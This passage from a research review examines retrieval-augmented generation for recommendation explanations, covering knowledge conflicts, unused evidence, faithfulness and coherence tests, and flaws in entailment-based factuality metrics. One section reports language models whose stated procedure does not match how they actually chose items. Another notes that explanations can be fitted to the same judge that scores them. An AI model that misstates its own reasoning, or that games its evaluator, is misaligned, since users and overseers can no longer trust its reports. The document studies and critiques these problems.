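Retrieved text may also contradict what a model learned in training. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created such conflicts by replacing names in passages. In one passage, they changed the country on which the United States declared war in 1917 from Germany to Taiwan. A model that relies on the altered passage should answer "Taiwan" when asked whom the US fought, but the model in the example still answered "Germany".

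They tested only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If the model gives the original answer to 20 of 100 altered questions, the substitute to 60 and something else to 20, the ratio is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. The last 20 answers are errors too, but they don't affect the ratio. In one case, the altered passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird", which was neither the original answer nor the substitute.

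The main model, a version of T5 trained on one passage per question, rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. Larger versions relied more on memory. On questions from the training data, the ratio measuring this reliance rose from below 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

Retrieval quality during training also mattered. When Longpre and colleagues trained the model with lower-ranked passages, which were less likely to contain the answer, it later relied more on memory. This makes sense because a model that often receives useless passages in training does better by ignoring them. Poor retrieval during training is therefore a second way for poor training data to weaken a generator's use of evidence, and Xie and colleagues cite it to explain the results for SUM and Optimus.

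Later experiments gave very different results, which *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to reconcile. In one experiment, models followed a false but fluently written passage 96% of the time. The quality of the writing may explain much of the difference, because replacing a name can leave a passage that makes little sense. In another experiment, models that received 50 to 100 passages at once gave the memorized answer less than 3.6% of the time.

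Newer models can also follow the text too readily. In a test that the same paper cites, GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible conflicting statement. For a hotel, this would mean repeating an outdated review even when the model could have answered correctly without it, so the explanation would be supported by the review but false.

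A model probably has few specific memories of a small hotel, so direct conflicts between its memories and the retrieved text should be rarer than with famous events. In Longpre and colleagues' main test, the memorization ratio was only 1.5% for questions whose answers hadn't appeared in training. The greater danger with a small hotel is that the model relies on a general expectation, such as that rooftop pools have unspoiled views.

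### Evidence that goes unused

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, try to measure how often a model has relevant evidence but doesn't use it. They split 4,500 medical and general-knowledge questions into about 35,000 smaller ones, called facets. A retriever fetched five passages for each facet, and three models answered it in three modes. In strict mode, a model had to answer only from the passages or return "no answer". In soft mode, it could also use its own knowledge. In the third mode, it answered without any passages.

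Comparing the modes gives five categories.

| Category | What happened | Medical | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | No relevant evidence found, strict mode gives no answer | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Overridden | Strict mode fails, but soft mode or no retrieval succeeds | 28.4% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned | Evidence on the topic contradicts or doesn't support the answer | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Helpful | No retrieval fails, strict mode succeeds | 38.1% | 37.6% |
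| Robust | All three modes succeed | 19.0% | 13.6% |

Models overrode retrieved evidence four to seven times as often as retrieval failed. Elchafei and colleagues conclude that the main problem is getting models to use the evidence, since retrieval usually finds it.

Their own example casts doubt on this. The question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American football game, went on to win the Heisman Trophy. The model answered neither facet in strict mode, but in soft mode it correctly named Billy Vessels. The first answer got a support score of 0.00 from an entailment model, and the second got only 0.103. Elchafei and colleagues describe the evidence for the second as insufficient, yet they put both facets in the "overridden" category because the retriever had given the passages high similarity scores. But a passage can be similar to a question without answering it. If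 the passages didn't contain the answer, not answering in strict mode was correct, and the fault lay with retrieval.

The results for individual models raise the same doubt. On the medical questions, the failure category contains 20.6% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's facets but only 0.2% of GPT-4o mini's. Both models were tested with the same facets and retriever, so retrieval quality can't have differed that much. The categories evidently depend on how each model behaves, and the "overridden" figures mix cases where the model ignored the evidence with cases where the evidence was insufficient, in unknown proportions.

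On complex medical questions, Gemini's F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 0.176 in strict mode, 0.357 in soft mode and 0.340 without retrieval. Strict mode, which requires the model to stay with the passages, made its answers less accurate, partly because a refusal scores zero. But in an explanation, a correct claim from memory is still unsupported, so a developer who wants supported explanations may have to accept that strict mode will leave some of them blank.

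### When better retrieval went with worse answers

Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, report that finding more of the relevant law can even make answers worse. They tested all 12 combinations of three retrievers, two rerankers and two generators on 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had sent to the government, each with an official's answer. For each question, the retriever found 200 passages of law. The reranker, a model that scores each passage against the question, put them in order, and the generator received the top 20.

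GPT-4o compared each generated answer with the official one. For each combination, Kim and Lee then fitted the equation

log odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × recall + β₂ × ranking quality

Recall is the share of the relevant laws that appear among the 200 passages, and ranking quality measures how close the relevant laws are to the front of the top 20. Similar equations were fitted for reaching the same conclusion as the official and for getting the answer wrong.

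In one combination with GPT-4o, going from no recall to full recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.27, while the same change in ranking quality multiplied them by 5.16. Kim and Lee conclude that too much retrieved material overwhelms the generator. But only four of the 36 coefficients for recall were statistically significant, all linked to worse answers, and about two would be expected by chance. The evidence for ranking is stronger, as 18 of its 36 coefficients were significant, all linked to better answers.

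There is also a problem with the explanation that extra relevant laws overwhelm the generator. The generator always received 20 passages, however many relevant laws the retriever had found. If two questions have the same ranking quality but one has higher recall, the extra relevant laws are probably further down the list, so the generator never receives them. Because each equation compares different questions within one system, higher recall may instead be more common on questions that are harder to answer.

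Retrieval still gave better results than no retrieval. GPT-4o's share of incorrect answers fell from 48.5% to between 41.2% and 43.4%. For EXAONE-3.5, a model built for Korean, it fell from 58.6% to between 24.2% and 28.0%, but mostly because the judge more often gave different verdicts when the two answers swapped places. The share of correct answers rose only slightly, from about 10% to at most 14.4% for either model.

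The study offers some support for the view that the generator matters most. The judge attributed 71% to 73% of GPT-4o's errors to misinterpreting the law and only 26% to 28% to relying on the wrong law. However, the retrievers also performed poorly, finding no relevant law for more than half the questions.

### Selection, abstention and training for support

Supporters of retrieval can accept much of this evidence and still dispute that the generator matters most. The error rate of Wang's system PURE, for example, more than quadrupled without its graph, and a reliable generator can't make up for missing evidence. Supporters can also point to ways of improving retrieval systems.

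Better selection is the most obvious of these. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) cites work in which a well-trained retriever significantly reduced hallucination, especially on unfamiliar subjects. In the legal study, although training the reranker on legal questions raised one retriever's ranking quality from 0.138 to 0.211, GPT-4o's share of correct answers with that retriever fell from 13.8% to 13.4%. Ranking quality predicted which questions a system would answer correctly, but improving it didn't reliably produce more correct answers.

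Abstention has clearer gains. Joren and colleagues trained a small model to predict errors from the generator's confidence in its answer and whether the context was sufficient. The system gives no answer if the predicted risk is above a threshold that the developer can choose. Compared with using confidence alone, this increased the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The gain was largest for Gemma on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, but there was none for Gemma on Musique, where it was right only 18.4% of the time.

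They rejected the simpler rule of abstaining whenever the context is insufficient, because models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. That objection is weaker for explanations. If the reviews don't support a claim about a hotel's view, the system can omit the claim or show the hotel's average rating, even though the claim might be true and the explanation will be less interesting without it.

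Teaching a generator to abstain is harder. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites the argument that ordinary training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Joren and colleagues tried to counter this by training models on examples with the answer "I don't know". The trained models often gave more correct answers but still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Mistral 3 could learn to abstain more, but then it answered fewer questions correctly.

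Training a generator to rely on its input has worked better. Longpre and colleagues added passages with replaced names to the training data and changed the answers to match, so that the model could succeed only by reading the passage. These additions were a quarter the size of the original training set. The table shows the effect.

| Questions | Memorization ratio before | After | Accuracy on unaltered passages before | After |
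|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 29.5% | 2.6% | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| New, answer seen in training | 27.1% | 1.9% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
| New, answer not seen in training | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| From news articles | 9.3% | 0.6% | 21.4% | 25.8% |

The model lost some accuracy on questions from its training data, where memory had been useful, but improved on all the new ones. It improved most on questions with unfamiliar answers, which are the most similar to questions about a small hotel that its training data didn't cover.

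More recent methods train a model on corrections of its own mistakes. The 2025 survey describes RAG-HAT, which detects hallucinations in a model's answers, rewrites them, and trains the model to prefer the corrected versions. A developer could apply this to hotel explanations by removing "unspoiled" from the sentence about the rooftop pool and training the generator to prefer the shorter version. This would require a detector that identifies which words the reviews don't support.

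## The case that a true explanation can still give the wrong reasons

Suppose PRAG had left out "unspoiled", so that the hotel's reviews supported everything the explanation said about the rooftop pool. The explanation would be true of the hotel, but it could still give the wrong reason for the recommendation. In the earlier example of a predicted rating of 4.8, the guest's taste for pools contributed nothing to the rating, so praise for the pool wouldn't explain it. On this view, retrieving more reviews can't solve the problem, because no review records why a system chose one hotel over another for a particular guest.

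Some developers treat factual accuracy and faithfulness to the system's reasoning as one problem. *MATRAG* (2026), which describes a recommender made of four cooperating agents, defines faithfulness as accurately reflecting the system's reasoning. It presents two direct solutions: grounding explanations in retrieved evidence and scoring how well they match the recommendation's rationale. *HELM* (2026), a framework for evaluating recommenders built on language models, also evaluates whether an explanation reflects the rationale, but its automatic check compares the attributes in the explanation with the item's record. This check can confirm, for example, that a hotel has a pool, but not that the pool affected the recommendation.

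### Three tests for unfaithful explanations

Xie, McAuley and Majumder (2022), in *On Faithfulness and Coherence of Language Explanations for Recommendation Systems*, tested five models that do not retrieve reviews (Att2Seq, NRT, PETER, PEPLER and PETER+). They looked for signs that a model's explanation and its rating had different bases.

To measure AIR (adversarial invariance ratio), the researchers took reviews with four or five stars and had another language model rewrite each one as a complaint. One original mentions a citadel monument, and the rewritten version calls the citadel "a disgrace to the city". They then compared the perplexities that the tested model gave to the two versions. If the model predicts that the guest will like the place, it should give the original a lower perplexity. AIR is the share of cases in which it does, so random choice would give 50%.

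MRR-AE (mean reciprocal rank against alternative explanations) measures how well the model picks out the real review from 100 others that the researchers edited to be about the same subject. For example, if the real review was about the breakfast buffet, a sentence in another review that called the room and service professional was changed to call the room and breakfast buffet professional. The model ranked all 101 reviews by perplexity and scored 1 if the real one came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Random ranking would average about 5%.

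| Model | AIR, movies | AIR, TripAdvisor | AIR, Yelp | MRR-AE, movies | MRR-AE, TripAdvisor | MRR-AE, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att2Seq | 14.6% | 43.5% | 47.9% | 23.5% | 19.2% | 23.5% |
| NRT | 55.8% | 43.0% | 55.8% | 15.1% | 18.2% | 22.6% |
| PETER | 60.3% | 47.3% | 49.4% | 18.1% | 22.0% | 26.3% |
| PEPLER | 70.0% | 63.3% | 21.0% | 16.6% | 16.3% | 7.3% |
| PETER+ | 19.1% | 52.0% | 55.7% | 27.9% | 20.2% | 27.9% |

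Most of the AIR scores are close to chance, so Xie and colleagues conclude that the link between a model's text and its rating is brittle. PEPLER did best on movies and hotels but predicted ratings worst, and they warn that a strong language model can give a false sense of explainability. The MRR-AE scores are mostly three to five times chance, but a model could get 20% by always ranking the real review fifth. Xie and colleagues infer that the generated text isn't firmly connected to the item.

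AIR scores are hard to interpret. A model that ignored sentiment would score about 50%, so ignoring sentiment can't explain scores as low as 14.6% and 21.0%. The rewriting probably changed more than the sentiment, and a short, fluent complaint can have a lower perplexity than clumsy praise. Att2Seq doesn't predict ratings, so its text can't misrepresent a prediction. The test also uses guests' reviews instead of the models' own explanations, and it never changes the predicted rating to see whether the text changes too. A poor score is a reason to distrust a model's explanations, but it doesn't show what caused any particular prediction.

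MRR-AE has a similar problem. The hotel's breakfast buffet may well be impressive, even if this guest didn't write that. A model that ranks an edited sentence praising the buffet above the real review may therefore have accurate information about the hotel and only fail to predict which true thing this guest wrote.

The remaining test, TLAE (text-label agreement error), does use the models' own explanations and ratings. Xie and colleagues trained a separate model to guess a star rating from review text alone, and calculated

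TLAE = average of (rating guessed from the explanation − rating the recommender predicted)²

If the recommender predicts 4.8 stars, an explanation that reads like a 4.5-star review has an error of 0.3², or 0.09, while a complaint about the slow lift that reads like a 2.3-star review has an error of 2.5², or 6.25.

NRT, PETER and PEPLER all scored 1.39 on movies, 0.84 on TripAdvisor and 1.18 on Yelp, which means typical gaps between text and rating of about 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 stars. Xie and colleagues take this as general agreement between the two. But identical scores are strange for three such different models, especially as PEPLER's ratings were much less accurate than the others'. Either the table contains an error or the measure barely depends on what the models wrote.

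### Explanations that contradict the rating

Raczyński, Lango and Stefanowski (2023), in *The Problem of Coherence in Natural Language Explanations of Recommendations*, checked by hand whether explanations matched the predicted ratings and found many that did not. The PETER+ model predicted one star for a film and explained that "the cast is very good". For a business on Yelp, it predicted five stars and explained that "the parking lot is always full". Both statements could be true, but neither explains its rating.

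Two annotators judged 200 cases from each dataset. The table shows how often the text matched the rating for PETER+, for CER (the paper's own model) and for the real reviews and ratings in the data.

| Source | Movies | TripAdvisor | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETER+ | 60.0% | 82.5% | 65.0% |
| CER | 63.5% | 89.0% | 68.0% |
| Real reviews | 70.0% | 74.0% | 73.5% |

More than a quarter of the real pairs failed, probably because the data contain only an extract from each review and because a diner who gives five stars may still complain about the parking. The rules were also strict, allowing only praise in text for a five-star rating. A model trained on such data learns that the text needn't match the rating.

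CER adds a small network that estimates the rating from the explanation alone, and training penalizes the squared difference between this estimate and the predicted rating. CER improved on PETER+ by 3 to 6.5 percentage points, which is small for 200 cases. When evaluated with an automatic classifier, CER also scored slightly higher on movies and Yelp but slightly lower on TripAdvisor.

An explanation can agree perfectly with a rating and still not give the reasons for it. "The pool is wonderful" and "the breakfast is wonderful" both fit a rating of 4.8, whatever produced it. Raczyński and colleagues acknowledge that CER's explanations may lack causality.

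### When a language model describes its own method

A general-purpose language model can choose items and explain the choice in the same answer, but its explanation may be wrong. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile tested this in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025) with 1,500 invented groups of four people. Each person had rated 25, 50 or 75 items on a scale from 0 to 100, and the items had no names or descriptions. Four small language models picked ten items for each group and explained their procedure.

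The researchers compared each list with the lists that standard procedures would produce. One procedure adds up everyone's ratings, which here gives the same list as averaging them. Another, called Most Pleasure, picks items by the highest rating that any one person gave them. With 25 items, Gemma 3's lists matched Most Pleasure more closely than adding up ratings (0.95 versus 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match), but 74% of its explanations described averaging. With 75 items, 64% of Mistral NeMo's explanations listed diversity as a consideration, although the only information it received about the items was their ratings.

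Different procedures produce lists that overlap a good deal, so a model's list resembling one procedure's doesn't prove that the model followed that procedure. Still, Gemma's explanations don't fit its choices very well, and retrieving facts about the items wouldn't have corrected those explanations.

### True of the item, wrong for the user

Wang makes a related objection that concerns the user's tastes. Suppose someone who likes warm, comforting films gets a recommendation for a prison drama about hope and redemption. An explanation that praises its realistic depiction of suffering would be true, but it would emphasize what this person usually avoids. Wang calls this preference inconsistency and defines it separately from factual hallucination:

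preference inconsistency: the explanation mentions a feature f that is not among those the user has liked before, and g(f) < τ

Here g(f) is how much the user would like the feature, and τ is a threshold. The condition on g lets an explanation mention something new that the user would probably enjoy.

Nobody can observe g directly, so Wang estimates it. A program collects the features the user has praised in past reviews, and a sentence encoder converts them into vectors. The estimate for a new feature is the cosine similarity between its vector and the average of the user's vectors, and the threshold is 0.4. Suppose a guest has praised pools and views, and an explanation mentions a pool, a terrace and conference rooms. The pool passes because the guest has praised pools. If the terrace has a similarity of 0.55 and the conference rooms 0.20, only the conference rooms fail, and the explanation's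 error rate is one in three.

Wang argues that ordinary retrieval makes such errors likely because it favors popular facts. In a graph of facts about films, "drama" links to thousands of titles, so it lies on a path between almost any user's history and almost any drama. Calling such a film a drama is accurate but explains little about why this user would like it.

PURE therefore filters the paths before the language model receives them. It first represents the user's current interest as a weighted average of past items, with more weight on those similar to the recommended one. It then scores each path p:

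score(p) = cosine similarity between p and the user's interest × average specificity of the points on p

specificity = 0.27 × structural + 0.31 × semantic + 0.42 × preference

The structural part falls as a point's number of links rises. If it were 1 divided by the square root of that number, a genre with 10,000 links would get 0.01 and a director with 100 links would get 0.10. The semantic part is high if a point's neighbors concern similar topics, and the preference part is high if the point resembles the user's interest. PURE picks five paths one at a time and lowers a path's score if it resembles those already chosen, so the explanation doesn't repeat itself.

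The table gives the average share of mentioned features that were inconsistent with the user's estimated preferences. The last three rows are versions of PURE with parts removed.

| System | Books | Movies and TV | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Flat | 58.1% | 51.2% | 68.2% |
| PEPLER | 55.5% | 49.5% | 46.7% |
| LLMXRec | 51.4% | 45.5% | 51.2% |
| LLM2ER | 49.8% | 42.5% | 59.1% |
| G-Refer | 45.5% | 31.5% | 55.2% |
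| PURE | 16.8% | 14.5% | 12.1% |
| PURE, unfiltered paths | 38.5% | 32.2% | 29.5% |
| PURE, direct facts only | 34.5% | 29.5% | 39.5% |
| PURE, no graph | 45.2% | 41.5% | 39.8% |

G-Refer had far fewer factual errors than the systems without retrieval, but it did worse on preferences than PEPLER and LLMXRec on Yelp. The versions of PURE give a cleaner comparison. On Yelp, retrieving only direct facts about the item removed most factual errors but left preference errors almost unchanged (39.5%, compared with 39.8%). Filtering the longer paths more than halved preference errors on all three datasets. This supports Wang's claim that retrieval can correct the facts in an explanation without choosing facts that matter to the user.

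PURE has an advantage on this measure, though, because both its filter and the measure reward similarity to the user's history. Wang also had graduate students choose whether PURE's or G-Refer's explanation better fitted a summary of the user's past reviews. The measure matched the majority choice in 74.5% to 84.2% of cases, depending on the dataset. But if the students usually preferred PURE, any measure that favored PURE would often match their choices. The students also had to guess at someone else's tastes.

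An explanation could pass both of Wang's tests and still misstate why the system recommended the hotel, for example if the only reason was that the hotel is popular with everyone.

### Checking whether a reason affects the ranking

Hou, Wang and Kang (2026), in *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales*, test the decision itself. Their system, PROVE-REC, writes a "preference proof" before recommending products. Suppose a shopper gave headphones five stars for comfort, gave earbuds two stars for a weak battery, and praised the microphone on a headset. PROVE-REC might write that the shopper prefers comfort, citing the headphone review, and avoids short battery life, citing the earbud review. A second pass then ranks products using only these claims and the two cited purchases, so the rest of the history, including the headset review, can't influence the ranking directly.

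"Proof" here means a list of claims that people can check, not a logical derivation. Hou and colleagues check two links in it. To find out whether a claim depends on the evidence it cites, they hide the cited review and measure how much less likely the model is to write the claim. They then hide a comparable review that the proof didn't cite, such as the one about the microphone:

grounding = claim's score with the other review hidden − claim's score with the cited review hidden

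To find out whether the claim affects the ranking, they delete it but leave its evidence in place:

influence = target's lead with the claim − target's lead without it

The target is the product the shopper chose next. Its lead is its score minus the highest score among a sample of other products. A test succeeds if the result is above zero. Training rewards success on both tests, and the table compares PROVE-REC with a version that writes the same kind of proof without this training.

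| Share of tests that succeeded | Grocery | Tools | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding, without the training | 51.9% | 51.1% | 50.9% |
| Grounding, PROVE-REC | 76.8% | 73.9% | 67.4% |
| Influence, without the training | 53.2% | 52.7% | 51.8% |
| Influence, PROVE-REC | 82.1% | 80.3% | 72.6% |

Without the training, both links were close to chance, so having a model write its reasons first did not ensure that they mattered. With the training, most claims passed. Changing only the proof's format moved the target's lead by about 0.02, while deleting a claim lowered it by 0.244 on the grocery data, so the model was responding to content. The trained model's recommendations also beat the best competing system's by 2% to 7.5%.

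Hou and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the failure rate. Every failed test adds at least log 2 to the training penalty, so the share of failures can't exceed the average penalty divided by log 2. This limit is very loose. For grounding on the grocery data, the limit is 96.8%, while 23.2% of tests failed.

A larger weakness of the influence test is that it measures the position of the product the shopper chose next, which on the grocery data was among the system's top ten only 6.6% of the time. Most of the tests therefore concern products the system wouldn't have shown, and a claim could affect their positions without affecting that of the product the system recommended. The proof also describes only the shopper, so if PROVE-REC recommended an uncomfortable headset, its claim that the shopper prefers comfort would still be correct.

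### Explanations that help someone decide

One answer to this objection is that an explanation of a recommendation needn't describe the system's reasoning. Wang and colleagues separate user-centric explanations, which suit a user's preferences, from model-centric explainability, which shows how the recommender works. Ni and colleagues call the sentences in their work "justifications". A traveller choosing between two hotels learns more from "guests love the rooftop pool" than from "the hotel's tendency added 0.3 to your rating". For this purpose, a true and relevant explanation can be enough.

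The critics partly accept this. Xie, McAuley and Majumder note that how a model should be evaluated depends on its use, and that a good model need not be faithful, plausible and coherent at once. They suggest telling users how to interpret the explanations. For example, a mention of barbecue pork ribs may indicate an interest in smokehouse food in general rather than in that dish.

It seems acceptable for a justification not to explain the decision, as long as it isn't presented as an explanation of it. "Guests praise the rooftop pool" makes no claim about the system, but "we chose this hotel because you like pools" does. A guest who is tired of pool hotels might read the second sentence and delete their old reviews of pools, which would achieve nothing if the system had picked the hotel for its popularity. A booking site that ranked hotels by commission could also truthfully praise their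 pools.

Readers are unlikely to notice the difference. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), 216 people rated explanations of film recommendations on six points, including whether they made the system more transparent, helped the reader understand the choice and made them want to watch the film. The highest-rated type came from a language model that had no information about the user's tastes or the recommender, and so made up a viewing history or a favorite genre. It averaged 3.63 out of 5, while explanations based on the recommender's actual path averaged 3.12. The path-based explanations were only about a sentence long, and readers generally preferred longer ones, so the gap doesn't reflect only a preference for invention. Still, the result means high transparency ratings are poor evidence that an explanation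 describes the system.

### Whether PRAG meets the objection

PRAG has a stronger claim to faithfulness than a system that writes an explanation after making a recommendation, because it uses the same latent query Q to predict the rating and to retrieve reviews. The match term in its rating formula also determines the question given to the generator.

However, an explanation can give reasons that didn't affect the rating, even when both use the same input. The overall average and the tendencies of the guest and hotel affect the rating without passing through Q. PRAG also subtracts the average query before it searches, but not before it predicts the rating. In the earlier example with two numbers, the rating would use the full query, (0.9, 0.4), while the search used only (0, 0.3) and found reviews of the pool. Suppose the match term were 0.5 times the first number of the full query, or 0.45.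 The guest's interest in pools would then determine the whole explanation but wouldn't affect the rating.

The generator can move the explanation further from the reasons for the predicted rating, because it writes after the prediction and chooses among several points in the retrieved reviews. Xie's thesis presents both PRAG and the three tests of faithfulness (AIR, MRR-AE and TLAE), but Xie doesn't report PRAG's scores on them. Those scores wouldn't show whether the explanations give the right reasons, because none of the tests measures what the rating depends on.

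A better test would adapt the method of Hou and colleagues. If PRAG explains a rating by praising the pool, researchers could remove the reviews that mention pools from the guest's and the hotel's histories and predict the rating again. They would then restore those reviews and remove the same number of equally positive reviews about something else, such as breakfast:

influence of the pool = rating without the breakfast reviews − rating without the pool reviews

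If the rating fell from 4.8 to 4.7 without the breakfast reviews and to 4.5 without the pool reviews, the influence would be the difference, 0.2, which would support the explanation. Over thousands of recommendations, an influence above zero in only about half of the cases would suggest that the stated reasons matter no more than others. The comparison should use several alternative topics, because breakfast might be unusually important or unimportant to a particular guest.

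Researchers would also have to retrain PRAG without the removed reviews, at least for a sample of cases. Its learned vectors for the guest and the hotel already reflect those reviews, so the reviews could still affect the rating after being removed from the input, and a faithful explanation would then appear unfaithful.

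## Whether entailment scores track truth

PRAG's explanations passed the factuality test 80% to 89% of the time, far more often than those of the older models, and much of the case for retrieval in recommendation depends on that difference. A pass means only that an entailment model detected a certain relation between the explanation and at least one review of the same item. A pass could be a poor indicator of truth if the test checked for the wrong relation, used the wrong reviews or made too many mistakes, or if the reviews themselves were wrong.

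### Which text has to entail which

A test of support must check whether the review entails the explanation. Xie and colleagues seem to intend this, since they call an explanation correct if an existing review could support it, but they describe checking whether the explanation entails the review. Their abstract uses the same reversed wording, as does their study of faithfulness, which compared explanations with the user's own review.

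The difference matters. Suppose a guest wrote that a hotel has a rooftop pool, and the hotel doesn't offer free breakfast.

| Explanation | Review entails explanation | Explanation entails review |
|---|---|---|
| "It has a pool" | Yes | No |
| "It has a rooftop pool" | Yes | Yes |
| "It has a rooftop pool and free breakfast" | No | Yes |
| "It has free breakfast" | No | No |

The explanation with the invented breakfast passes when the test is reversed. Adding a claim to a text doesn't remove anything the text already entails, so a model could invent any number of claims without a penalty. The true statement that the hotel has a pool fails because it doesn't say the pool is on the roof. A reversed test measures whether an explanation covers everything in at least one review, which is closer to recall than to precision. It would also fail to detect "unspoiled" in PRAG's sentence about the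 rooftop pool.

The published scores are circumstantial evidence that an explanation had to entail a review to pass, rather than be entailed by one. The TripAdvisor data have about 51 reviews per hotel, so at least one review should nearly always support bland praise such as "the rooms are very nice", a PEPLER explanation printed in *FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025). Yet only 11.0% of PEPLER's hotel explanations passed. That makes more sense if the explanation had to entail a review, because most reviews contain more than such a short statement. But PEPLER may also have generated many false or garbled sentences, so the direction remains unclear. Running the same entailment model on the same explanations in both directions would settle it.

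Another measure shows how much a score can rise when extra claims carry no penalty. *MAPLE* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) passes an explanation of a restaurant if it mentions any feature, such as a dish, from the restaurant's training reviews. The paper's model, also called MAPLE, predicts which topics a diner cares about and can combine several in one explanation. On a 2023 set of Yelp reviews, the pass rate was 54.8% with one topic, 72.5% with two, 79.4% with three and 83.4% with four. The sentences also got longer, so they had more chances to mention a matching feature.

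Yang and colleagues tested MAPLE with three topics it had predicted itself and with the one correct topic from the diner's own review. With the correct topic, it named a feature from that review 33.3% of the time, up from 20.7%, but its pass rate on the factuality measure was about ten points lower, at 69.1%. The version that more often matched what the diner wrote about therefore appeared to be less factual.

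### Which reviews count as evidence

The choice of reviews changes the scores even more. Xie uses "Entail" both for scores against all of an item's training reviews and for scores against only the user's own review.

| Model | Any review: movies | Any review: TripAdvisor | Any review: Yelp | Own review: movies | Own review: TripAdvisor | Own review: Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att2Seq | 25.6% | 12.2% | 35.9% | 6.6% | 2.7% | 5.6% |
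| NRT | 36.1% | 10.0% | 31.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| PETER | 29.0% | 17.5% | 44.5% | 8.2% | 3.5% | 7.9% |
| PEPLER | 17.9% | 11.0% | 16.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| PETER+ | 40.0% | 32.6% | 59.4% | 27.7% | 24.2% | 24.3% |

When only the user's own review counts, rather than any review, PETER's score on Yelp falls from 44.5% to 7.9% and NRT's from 31.4% to 1.4%. PETER+ keeps the largest share of its score on all three datasets, as expected, since it receives a word from the user's own review. Among the four models that receive no such word, NRT drops from first to last on movies.

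The two sets of scores may come from different training runs, and at least one table seems to contain a labelling error. NRT's typical rating error is 0.95 stars on movies and 0.79 on hotels in one set of results, but 0.79 and 0.95 in the other. PEPLER's figures are reversed in the same way, so someone probably swapped the movie and hotel columns. If the entailment scores have the same problem, NRT drops from first to last on hotels instead of movies. The swap would not affect the Yelp figures.

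A rule that accepts any review also lets contradictory explanations pass. If one guest loved the breakfast and another hated it, "the breakfast is excellent" and "the breakfast is awful" both match a review. Restaurants in the older Yelp data have about 64 reviews each, of which perhaps 50 are in the training set. Suppose 2% of customers find the breakfast awful and say so. The chance that at least one of 50 reviews contains the complaint is

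1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

so a model that invented the complaint would usually pass.

Yang and colleagues object that the rule can also be too strict. An explanation that combines one guest's remark about the noodles with another's about the service may fail because no single review supports both. The objection is sound if a review has to entail the explanation. If the explanation has to entail a review instead, combining remarks doesn't make it fail.

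*Enhancing Recommendation Explanations through User-Centric Refinement* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) keeps the name "Entail" but uses a language model to judge whether the existing reviews support all the information in an explanation. This avoids the reversed direction and the problem with combined remarks. With this result, there are four published estimates of how factual PETER's restaurant explanations are.

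| An explanation passes if | PETER on Yelp |
|---|---|
| It mentions one feature found in the restaurant's reviews (Yang and colleagues) | 70.4% |
| It entails any training review of the restaurant, as described (Xie and colleagues) | 44.5% |
| Existing reviews support all of it (Zhang and colleagues) | 29.5% |
| It entails the user's own review, as described (Xie and colleagues) | 7.9% |

The researchers trained PETER separately and didn't all use the same version of the data, and Zhang and colleagues sampled only 200 users, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points. But these differences are unlikely to account for most of the range from 7.9% to 70.4%, so a hallucination rate means little without the rule used to calculate it.

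### Explanations that copy their evidence

Any sentence entails itself, so a system that quotes a review passes the entailment test in either direction. Maynez and colleagues gave a similar warning about summarizers that copy an article's first sentence. PRAG can benefit from quoting reviews more easily than the older models, because it retrieves from the item's existing reviews and the test looks for a match among reviews from the same collection. The older models never receive the text of those reviews when generating explanations.

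PRAG's score still has some meaning. Retrieval is meant to give the generator real reviews to draw on, and a claim quoted from a guest's review is better supported than a guessed one. SUM and Optimus drew on the same reviews and did much worse, so access to them doesn't guarantee a good score. But the score doesn't distinguish a system that identifies what is generally true of a hotel from one that repeats whatever a single guest wrote. It also doesn't measure the variety a system may lose by copying.

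A fairer test would randomly split each hotel's reviews, giving one half to the retriever and using the other half for checking. A sentence about the rooftop pool would still pass, because guests in both halves are likely to mention the pool. A claim that only one guest made would usually fail. The test should also score real reviews, which Xie and colleagues' results do not include. Real reviews need not entail one another. If only half of them passed, PRAG's 80% would partly reflect its repetition of what others had already written.

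An explanation can also pass an entailment check without making a claim. Sani and colleagues print one PRAG explanation from each of three datasets, two of them unfinished. The one for a Yelp business is "The attitude of the staff", and the one for a film breaks off in the middle of a name. No review can contradict the Yelp phrase, and an entailment model might well score it as entailed if a review contains the same words. Sani and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the faults of existing systems, so the examples don't show how common such fragments are.

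A system can also improve its score by using similar scores as feedback. Zhang and colleagues' RefineX uses GPT-3.5 to rewrite PETER's explanations over several rounds, and between rounds it receives automatic scores for qualities such as factuality. It raised the pass rate on Yelp from 29.5% to 83.5%. If the same judge provides the feedback and the final score, some of the gain may come from fitting the explanations to that judge.

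### How often checkers agree with people

Even with the right direction and the right reviews, the checker makes mistakes. The best version of the sentence-pair method that Laban and colleagues published in 2021 had a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on summaries, compared with 50% for guessing. More recent checkers have improved on this less than one might expect, although their tests are harder and more varied.

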